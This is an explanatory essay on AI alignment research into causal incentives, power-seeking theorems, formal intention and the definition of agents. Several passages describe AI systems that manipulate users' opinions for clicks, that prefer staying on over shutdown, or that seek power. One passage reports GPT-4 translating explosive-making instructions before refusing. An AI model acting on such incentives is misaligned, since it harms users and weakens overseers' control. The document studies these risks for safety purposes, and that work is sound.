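In the forum post *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through *X*, and the second affects it in every other way. *X* has an instrumental control incentive if changing the first copy would change the agent's utility.

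In the recommender example, the polarising post is optimal and yields 0.62. If the copy that works through opinion switches to the ordinary post, the user still sees the polarising post but holds the opinion that an ordinary post would have left. The yield drops to 0.38, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The effect on opinion is the only reason to choose the polarising post, because the ordinary post is better by 0.1 when opinion is held fixed in either column of the table.

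The criterion is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through *X*:

*D* → … → *X* → … → *U*

If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* behaves the same under every decision. If no path leads from *X* to a utility, changing *X* does not affect the utility. Either way the difference in the definition is zero, which proves soundness. Completeness follows from a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but would get 0 if *X* behaved as it does under decision 0.

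The definition excludes side effects by design. If every optimal policy changed the user's opinion but that opinion had no effect on clicks, the agent would have no instrumental control incentive on it. In his thesis, Carey adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, which includes side effects.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues use the criterion to redesign the recommender. The new system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The post still affects the user's opinion, but no arrow runs from the altered opinion to the reward. This removes the path *D* → *O* → *U* and therefore the instrumental control incentive on opinion. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

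In the example, suppose that an ordinary post leaves users' opinions unchanged. The model then predicts a click rate of 0.48 for the ordinary post and 0.38 for the polarising one, so the recommender chooses the ordinary post. This lowers the company's actual click rate from 0.62 to 0.48.

The redesign works only if the model's prediction is about the *original* user. If the model included each post's effect on the user's opinion, it would predict 0.62 for the polarising post and 0.48 for the ordinary one, and the recommender would go back to showing the polarising post. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were the only one on offer. Removing the incentive leaves the arrow from post to opinion in place, and later work found that a recommender redesigned this way may still influence its users.

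### Informal arguments and the power-seeking theorems

Everitt and colleagues chose the word "instrumental" with an older idea in mind, the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, trace this idea to Steve Omohundro, who proposed it in 2008, and to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2012 "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet into computer hardware to help it do so.

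These informal arguments assume an intelligent agent with some final goal and conclude that it will probably want resources and survival whatever that goal is. Critics, including Yann LeCun, have replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. Soares, an architect of MIRI's agenda, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote a formal treatment for a 2016 AAAI workshop. Turner developed his own in Alignment Forum posts, and it became a NeurIPS 2021 paper. Turner and colleagues thank Ryan Carey, among others, for feedback.

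Turner and colleagues study what optimal policies look like for *most* reward functions in Markov decision processes with finitely many states. For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Staying on is optimal in the four that give the 3 to A or B, and shutting down is optimal in the other two.

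Swapping two rewards proves the same thing for any set of rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best option, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A makes staying on best. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions never become the same one after a swap. Those that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. In the theorems, "most" means that for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour one option as favour the other.

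The general theorem replaces A with a set of long-run outcomes. If one option's outcomes contain a copy of another's, with only the states renamed, then most reward functions favour the option with more outcomes. The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with each other's alternatives, so that rewards can be swapped without affecting the rest. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

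Turner and colleagues also define power itself, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state *s*:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* under reward function *R*, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s*, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between A and B has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

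The action that leads to more power is still not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is usually a detour. They also note that real tasks often hide part of the state from the agent, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of shuffling them at random. They say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

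Bostrom lets both the environment and the goal vary, while Turner and colleagues fix the environment and vary the goal. Everitt and colleagues fix both and draw conclusions about a particular variable. Their method is more useful to someone designing a particular system, because the absence of a path in the causal diagram proves that there is no instrumental control incentive, whereas a theorem about most reward functions leaves open whether a given one is an exception. But the analyst must think of the variable first, so the method will miss an incentive to influence the off switch if nobody includes it in the diagram. The causal results also don't predict that agents with different goals will want the same things.

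### What the criteria leave out

The four criteria apply to a single decision, so they are hard to use when several agents adapt to one another. The forum post considers two workarounds. The first is to hold all but one of the decisions fixed, but real agents would adapt if, for example, an opponent acquired new information. The second is to treat all the decisions as one, but this works only for a single agent and hides which decision an incentive belongs to.

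Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the single-agent analysis misses an incentive. An actor-critic learner has an actor, which chooses actions to get a high score, and a critic, which sets the scores and tries to predict reward. The state of the world does not lie on a path from the actor's decision to the score, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on it. Yet the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to reward, so the actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state. The group has since found a complete criterion for value of information when one agent makes several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough.

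The criteria also give only yes-or-no answers. With the numbers above, the recommender gains 0.24 through the user's opinion, but the graph would look the same if the gain were a hundredth of that. An engineer worried about several possible incentives can't use the graph to rank them.

The analyst must also know the causal graph, and data on the system's behavior may not be enough to determine it. Suppose a decision affects *X*, and *X* affects the utility. A diagram with separate arrows from the decision to *X* and to the utility, but none from *X* to the utility, can fit the same statistics under every policy, yet it contains no instrumental control incentive on *X*. Designers can be sure of the arrow from clicks to reward because they chose the objective, but the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about how people respond to posts. Everitt and colleagues also concede that causal diagrams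 are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### From incentive to intention

An instrumental control incentive shows that an agent's influence over a variable matters to its utility, but not that this influence is why the agent acts as it does. Suppose ordinary posts become more attractive, so that the bonus for showing one rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The ordinary post now yields 0.68 and the polarising post still yields 0.62, so the recommender shows the ordinary post. But if the user saw the ordinary post and held the opinion that the polarising one would have produced, the yield would be 0.92. This differs from 0.68, so the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though it has stopped polarising.

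In 2021, Everitt and colleagues described a notion of intention from Max Kleiman-Weiner and others as more refined than their own in this respect, but not properly formalised. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, including Everitt, AAMAS 2024) gives a formal definition. The idea is that an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

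The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative $\hat\pi$ that it could have followed. An agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a setting **e** if that variable belongs to a set **Y** for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}].$$

The right-hand side is the utility of the alternative policy when each variable in **Y** keeps the value it would have had under π, but only in the settings *W* lists for that variable. The setting **e** must be among those listed for the variable in question. Neither **Y** nor any of the lists may contain more than is needed to make the inequality true.

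Using a set of variables allows for mixed motives. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and none of these alone would be enough to make her give. She intends all three, but not to receive the charity's newsletter, because the inequality holds without it. The lists of settings separate what the agent brought about from what would have happened anyway. With the original numbers, the recommender earns 0.62 by polarising. An ordinary post would earn 0.72 if users kept the opinions that the polarising post gives them, so the inequality holds. Fixing the opinions of only the six in ten users whom the post changes is enough, so the recommender intends to agitate those users, but not the two in ten who are always agitated.

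With the higher bonus for ordinary posts, the recommender has an incentive to influence users' opinions but does not intend to keep users calm. If users' opinions after a polarising post were the same as after an ordinary one, the polarising post would earn only 0.38, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary post. The recommender would still show ordinary posts, so keeping users calm is not its reason for showing them.

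Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. Telling the two apart requires knowing the functions and probabilities in addition to the graph, and for intention also the policy that the agent actually follows.

The definition also corrects a result of Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 formal account of intention. Suppose a recommender seeks watch time, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. That outcome is best for the recommender, but the recommender can't cause it. Under the earlier account, the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent's decision must be an actual cause of whatever the agent intends, so the recommender doesn't intend that outcome.

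"Cause" here means cause according to the agent's own model of the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because in his model they were two different people.

An AI system's model is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on the system's model if the system would choose an optimal policy after every intervention and departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain.

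Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the end of each level. One agent, trained only on such levels, runs to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Another, trained with coins in many places, stops heading for the end once a coin is within reach. They conclude that only the agent trained on varied levels intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that they could not check every smaller set of outcomes, as the definition requires.

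The paper's tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, consist of a few conversations and are illustrations more than measurements. In one, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition of intention, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

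In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case, like Louis, it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along and given more weight to being harmless once the explosive was named, in which case the implication could be right. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the conversation alone, because the added sentence may have changed GPT-4's model of the situation or its goals, as well as guaranteeing that the user knew how to make C-4.

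## What makes a system an agent?

The incentive criteria apply to a diagram in which someone has already marked one node as a decision and another as a utility. The choice of nodes looks obvious for a recommender system but not for a training set-up with several interacting parts, and a wrong choice leads to wrong conclusions about incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Based on this definition, it describes experiments that would reveal which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

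The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom an agent acts for reasons. A firm chooses a price because it expects that price to maximise its profit. If the firm learned that its customers had begun to care more about price, it would probably charge a different amount. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

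The firm and the rock may both currently have the best possible effect. They differ in what they would do in other circumstances, so an observer who only watches them can't be sure which is the agent. The observer has to change how the world responds to the system's actions, make sure the system can find out about the change, and see whether its policy changes.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*), ends up in one of the outer squares (*X*), and gets a utility (*U*) of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 if not. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*.

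They then add a mechanism variable for each of *D*, *X* and *U* to represent how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of *X*, written $\tilde X$, is the slip parameter *p*. The mechanism of *U*, $\tilde U$, is the cheese parameter *q*. The mechanism of *D*, $\tilde D$, is the mouse's decision rule. Each mechanism has an arrow into its own variable and may also have arrows into other mechanisms. The result is a mechanised causal graph, and *D*, *X* and *U* are its object-level variables.

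If the mouse decides to go right, it can reach the right square and find cheese there, or slip to the left square and find cheese there. Its chance of success is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Deciding to go left succeeds in the remaining 0.30 of cases. Other values of *p* and *q* give:

| *p* (ice) | *q* (cheese) | Going right | Going left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
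| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

When *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change starts going left, so the graph has an arrow $\tilde U$ → $\tilde D$. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way also changes its rule, so there is an arrow $\tilde X$ → $\tilde D$. The change has to be large enough to alter the mouse's choice. An experimenter who only lowered *q* to 0.6 would miss the first arrow, because going right would still succeed with probability 0.55.

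The mouse can learn about such changes by playing many rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every round, which gives the mouse time to adapt. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as lifting the mouse into the left square once, applies to a single round after the mouse has finished learning and does not affect its rule. These correspond to the pre-policy and post-policy interventions described earlier.

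Mechanised graphs come from the group's work on games. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) uses them to show how players' decision rules depend on the probabilities that govern a game. Outside game theory, arrows between mechanisms are unusual. Philip Dawid drew similar parameter variables in 2002 and acknowledged that they might be linked, but didn't pursue the idea. Much of causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are not linked. For instance, countries differ in altitude, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. A decision rule breaks this assumption because it changes when other mechanisms do. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods based on the assumption may fail on data from systems that contain agents, such as sociological data.

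### Telling goals from means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues call some links between mechanisms terminal. A link from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when *W* no longer affects anything downstream. This means that *W* matters for its own sake.
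- $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ when *V* no longer affects anything downstream. This means that *V* was adapting for the sake of its consequences.

The experimenter removes a variable's effects by changing the mechanisms of its children so that they no longer depend on it. In the mouse example, setting *p* to 0.5 makes the mouse's position independent of its decision, and setting *q* to 0.5 makes the utility independent of the mouse's position.

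The link $\tilde U$ → $\tilde D$ is terminal because it meets both conditions. It meets the first because *U* has no children, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse keeps responding to the cheese. It meets the second because, when *p* is 0.5, either direction succeeds half the time wherever the cheese usually is, so the mouse has no reason to respond. The link $\tilde X$ → $\tilde D$ fails the first condition because, when *q* is 0.5, either direction succeeds half the time however slippery the ice is, so the mouse stops responding to the ice.

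The second condition excludes variables that change for ordinary physical reasons. A warmer climate might make the ice more slippery, but it would do so even if the mouse's position had no consequences.

### The three algorithms

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph. To decide whether to draw an arrow from *W* to *V*, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, varies *W*, and checks whether the distribution of *V* changes. Repeating this for every ordered pair gives all the arrows. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and so thirty pairs. The algorithm then tests whether each link between mechanisms is terminal.

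Zachary Kenton also summarised the paper in an Alignment Forum post, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). When a reader asked how much computation the method needed, he estimated that its running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow at roughly that rate, but testing one pair can mean trying every combination of values for the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

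Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph, which is a causal influence diagram that can have more than one agent. For each terminal link from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, the algorithm marks *V* as a decision and *W* as a utility. It marks everything else as a chance node, so a graph with no links between mechanisms contains no agents. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal links connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse's graph, the only terminal link runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so *D* is a decision, *U* is its utility and *X* is a chance node.

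Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph. It gives every variable a mechanism, then works out which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to. To test a variable *V*, it gives *V* an extra parent and uses d-separation to check whether, given the decision and everything the agent observes, that parent could carry information about the utilities that the agent's decision can affect. If it could, the algorithm draws a link from $\tilde V$ to the decision rule. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised this test for games in 2003. The link is terminal if *V* is one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect *V* without going through another of the agent's utilities.

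Under the assumptions given below, running algorithm 3 on a game graph and then algorithm 2 on the result returns the original graph. Starting with a mechanised graph and running the algorithms in the opposite order may not return the original, because a mechanised graph can contain links that a game graph cannot show, such as one chance variable's mechanism responding to another's. The group's earlier analysis of the redesigned recommender is ambiguous for this kind of reason.

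### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph from any system that satisfies five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility in it. A decision connects to a utility if it can affect that utility without going through another of the agent's utilities.
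2. Every agent responds optimally to every intervention on the mechanisms. If there are several agents, their policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal links.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, or set it to any constant if it has no causes.

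Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms find every decision by taking a path from the decision to a utility and making each variable on it copy the one before, as in the completeness proofs for incentives. The agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, so that the utility is 1 when the decision is 0, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the link. If the experimenter cuts off the decision's effects, all rules become equally good and the assumption about ties ensures that the agent stops responding, so the link is terminal.

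The algorithms also find no false utilities. Suppose *W* is not a utility, and the experimenter has cut off its effects and fixed every mechanism except the agent's decision rule under test. Then changing $\tilde W$ can't change the agent's expected utility, so the agent does not respond.

The fourth assumption directly rules out false decisions, so that part of the theorem needs almost no proof. The theorem shows that the algorithms correctly describe a system that is known to be a game, but not that everything they mark as a decision belongs to an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions algorithm 2 will still find a decision, but may also produce false positives. These conditions are that the variables include the agent's utility or an intermediate variable leading to it, that the agent cares about that variable enough for it to shape the agent's behaviour, that some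 available intervention changes the best policy, and that the agent can respond to that intervention.

The optimality assumption is also strong. A mouse that learns slowly might keep going to the right long after the cheese has moved, and the algorithms would then fail to identify it as an agent.

### Earlier definitions

Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with several others, and four of the works they cite are Alignment Forum posts. They do not object to Dennett's definition, which is based on the "intentional stance" we take when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They describe their definition as either an alternative to Dennett's or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads him. They say the same about the definition from cybernetics, in which an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective.

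Laurent Orseau and colleagues gave the intentional stance a mathematical form in 2018. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by referring to an objective. The two groups overlap. Shane Legg co-wrote both the 2018 paper and "Agent Incentives", and Orseau commented on "Discovering Agents" before it came out.

Kenton and colleagues object that compression doesn't work when there are few possible behaviours. The mouse's rule is either "left" or "right", which is as short as a description can be. This is a problem for a single choice, but less of one for a long record of the mouse following cheese, because "it goes where the cheese usually is" could be much shorter than the record. Kenton and colleagues also object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so may classify the rock in the pipe as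 an agent. This seems right, because we can't tell from behaviour alone that a system behaves ideally by accident. However, a compression test needs only observations, while Kenton and colleagues need experiments that may be impossible to carry out.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of targets, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. Overwriting a variable mid-run would make most programs crash or give a wrong answer, but this one improves the new guess and arrives at the same number. A team of builders is another example, because if someone removes a few walls overnight, the team will put them back. A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, though it can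 recover from fewer kinds of disturbance.

Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which part is the environment. Flint left this open on purpose. He considers the whole system together because he was strongly influenced by Demski and Garrabrant's account of the problems caused by separating an agent from its world. He does offer a measure, called duality, of how far a given system can be divided. A robot moving a vase scores highly because the two are clearly distinct, but it makes no sense to ask which part of a growing tree is doing the optimising. The objection is a good reason to want a different definition for drawing diagrams, but it doesn't show that Flint's definition fails at its own purpose.

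Kenton and colleagues also doubt that one could identify a system's decisions by looking for ways to redirect it towards a new target, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint's condition is stricter. A microscopic change, such as editing a few of the robot's memory registers, must leave the system optimising for something else, so pushing the vase would not count. But those registers contain the robot's goal, not its decisions, so the doubt is mostly justified.

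The ball in the valley shows how much the two definitions differ. Flint tests a system by disturbing its state, while Kenton and colleagues change what its actions lead to. If the ball comes to rest on a switch that turns on a lamp, rewiring the switch to open a door will not change how the ball rolls, so the ball is not an agent by the causal definition. Flint would agree, because he regards only some optimising systems as agents.

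Richard Ngo's 2020 definition of a goal-directed system is much more demanding. Such a system understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, chooses among them by their outcomes, takes distant effects into account, is unified behind one plan, and adapts that plan as circumstances change. Kenton and colleagues reply that they want to define a weaker kind of agency and that each of Ngo's traits is open to interpretation. Both points are fair, but Ngo offered the list as a starting point and treated every trait as a matter of degree. He also wanted to know when an AI would seek large-scale power, a question that doesn't arise for a simple agent such as a mouse looking for cheese. Kenton and colleagues think their definition is still useful for his purpose. In their view, only a system that adapts can be trying to influence something, rather than influencing it incidentally.

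Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2021 that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. Kenton and colleagues say this closely matches their definition. In the mouse's graph, the decision comes first, then the position, then the cheese, but the links between mechanisms run backwards, from $\tilde U$ and $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

In another example from Kenton and colleagues, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option *X* and receives a reward *U*. Its policy in the second round depends on its reward in the first, which depends on the mechanism that sets rewards. Omitting the first round's choice and reward from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a single arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. This arrow summarises what the algorithm learned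 from the past, so nothing travels back in time even though the arrow appears to run backwards. The match with Garrabrant therefore depends on his qualification that the future acts only through the agent's model of it.

For a broader survey, Kenton and colleagues refer readers to a literature review on goal-directedness that Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman posted in 2021.

### Thermostats and trained policies

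If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent under the causal definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent under that definition.

Kenton and colleagues give the same answer for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the policy will not change if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the new environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent and the trained policy usually isn't. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that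 simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Whether a system counts as an agent thus depends on where the analyst draws its boundary, even for the rock. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would be an agent.

Roman Leventov, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, wrote that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it highly counterintuitive to call a thermostat together with its creation process an agent. He suggested a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist". Carey, who did not co-write the paper, asked under zac_kenton's post whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that a reflex would be different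 if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, and that the same applies to the ant. He also wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

The distinction matters for AI systems that adapt without changing their weights. Suppose a trained mouse with frozen weights can see the cheese and always goes towards it. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse usually goes left, but its rule for turning what it sees into a direction hasn't changed, so strictly it fails the test. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify if, partway through a game, its moves begin to have the opposite effect and it reverses them. The definition allows an analyst either to treat the model's response to the whole history of the game as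 one fixed rule, and find no agent, or to treat what it has learned so far as a mechanism and its current way of playing as the rule, and find one.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose an alternative that leaves out the creation process. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and must act on its beliefs about it. Biehl and Virgo assume that one knows how a machine's internal state changes with its inputs and determines its outputs. They look for an interpretation that assigns a belief to each internal state and a goal to the machine. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change with each input as Bayes' theorem requires and the outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and that goal. They call the machine together with its interpretation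 an agent.

Whether such an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, so the beliefs can be wrong. A frozen mouse that goes right after the cheese has moved could still be an agent, one that believes the cheese is on the right. This fits the common intuition that a trained policy can have goals of its own. But the definition also appears to admit trivial agents. One could interpret a rock as perfectly solving a problem in which every action has the same reward. Biehl and Virgo also require exact Bayesian reasoning, and say they chose their assumptions for precision, not because they thought them especially realistic for living organisms. Their method needs complete knowledge of a system's internal workings but no experiments on its environment, while the causal method needs the experiments but can treat the system as a black box.

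### Two kinds of game that the algorithms get wrong

Algorithm 2 makes mistakes when a game breaks the first assumption. In an assistance game, a human knows what she wants and a robot has to work it out from what she does. They each make two decisions and share a single utility. Kenton and colleagues believe algorithm 1 produces the right mechanised graph. But algorithm 2 groups everything that terminal links connect. All four decisions connect to the same utility, so the algorithm reports one agent instead of two.

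This failure is awkward because assistance games are a proposal for making AI systems helpful, and an analyst would want to tell the human from the robot. Kenton and colleagues suggest using memory to separate them, since a single agent that remembered its earlier decisions and observations would not have to guess its own preferences, but they leave the details to future work. A person who forgot what she wanted this morning and worked it out from her notes could produce much the same graph.

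The other kind of game has an agent whose decision cannot affect its own utility. Suppose a manager decides each day whether to put a free lunch in the office or the canteen. Without seeing where it is, a worker decides where to sit, and he gains if he is near the lunch. The manager gains if he sits in the office. On any given day, moving the lunch does not move the worker, who has already sat down. But if the manager usually puts it in the office, he will learn to sit there. Her decision rule affects her utility even though no single decision does:

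$\tilde A$ → $\tilde B$ → *B* → $U^A$

Here *A* is the manager's decision, *B* is the worker's, and $U^A$ is the manager's utility. Kenton and colleagues show that algorithm 2 marks both *A* and $U^A$ as chance nodes in games like this, so it fails to identify the manager as an agent. A sensible manager would use her influence over the worker's habits, but the second and third assumptions rule this out by making each agent take the other's rule as given. The manager is then indifferent about where the lunch goes. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real systems learn to exploit this kind of influence.

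### Dependence on the choice of variables

Which variables count as decisions and utilities also depends on what else is in the graph. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its reading. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility, since the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes its utility.

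These results are consistent because the meaning of the thermometer's mechanism depends on the graph. If the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how manufacturers turn blueprints into thermometers, but without the blueprint it is the whole process that determines which thermometer gets made, including the designer's choices. In general, the algorithms mark the causes of a missing utility as utilities and the effects of a missing decision as decisions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a frame, the modeller's choice of variables.

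It is less clear whether the presence of an agent also depends on the frame. In the comments under his post, zac_kenton said he expected that it does not, though he had no results to prove it and knew that the number of agents could change. The paper, however, says that a coarser choice of variables may affect whether one discovers agents at all. A very fine choice could also cause trouble. If each variable recorded the contents of one small region of space, none would correspond to the mouse, which moves from region to region.

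Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables and mechanisms that they know how to measure and intervene on. Leventov argued that this advice undermines much of the paper. If the modeller can't intervene on a mechanism and sees it only through its effects on an object-level variable, in his view it is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". He also pointed out that people can change a policy in response to a single event. The mouse's rule stays fixed within a round, but someone capable of reflection may revise their rule halfway through, and others may plan for this. The separation between mechanisms and ordinary variables then breaks down.

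### An experiment or a clarification?

Carey's main objection was that a physical system doesn't come with its variables divided into mechanisms and other variables. To apply the definition, one would have to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the agent's influence on the world. He doubted that these questions had objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but said that playing a game repeatedly provides a natural one, as in the example of the algorithm that chooses among options. This answers Carey's objection for systems that learn over many similar rounds, but it is less helpful for the ant, whose rounds are generations, or for one-time decisions.

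Everitt also said that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant", because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. A reader replied that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He thought it important that one could run the experiments in principle, because this grounds our thinking even if nobody runs them. He also said that automatically discovering graphs had never been the purpose of causal influence diagrams.

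On this view the five assumptions are less of a problem, since a thought experiment can stipulate them. The definition still gives only a yes-or-no answer. A mouse that changes its rule when the cheese moves is an agent, and so is a person who spends years on a plan and revises it at every setback, but the graph doesn't show how strongly either pursues a goal.

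## How can one measure whether a system pursues a goal?

In 2018, six years before the causal group published a measure of goal-directedness, forum writers were debating whether coherence arguments show that every sufficiently rational agent must pursue a goal. Suppose a shopper prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If she has a banana, she will pay a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana, so she ends up with a banana again but has lost three pennies. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes the general idea that anyone who departs from probability and expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, one for which some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

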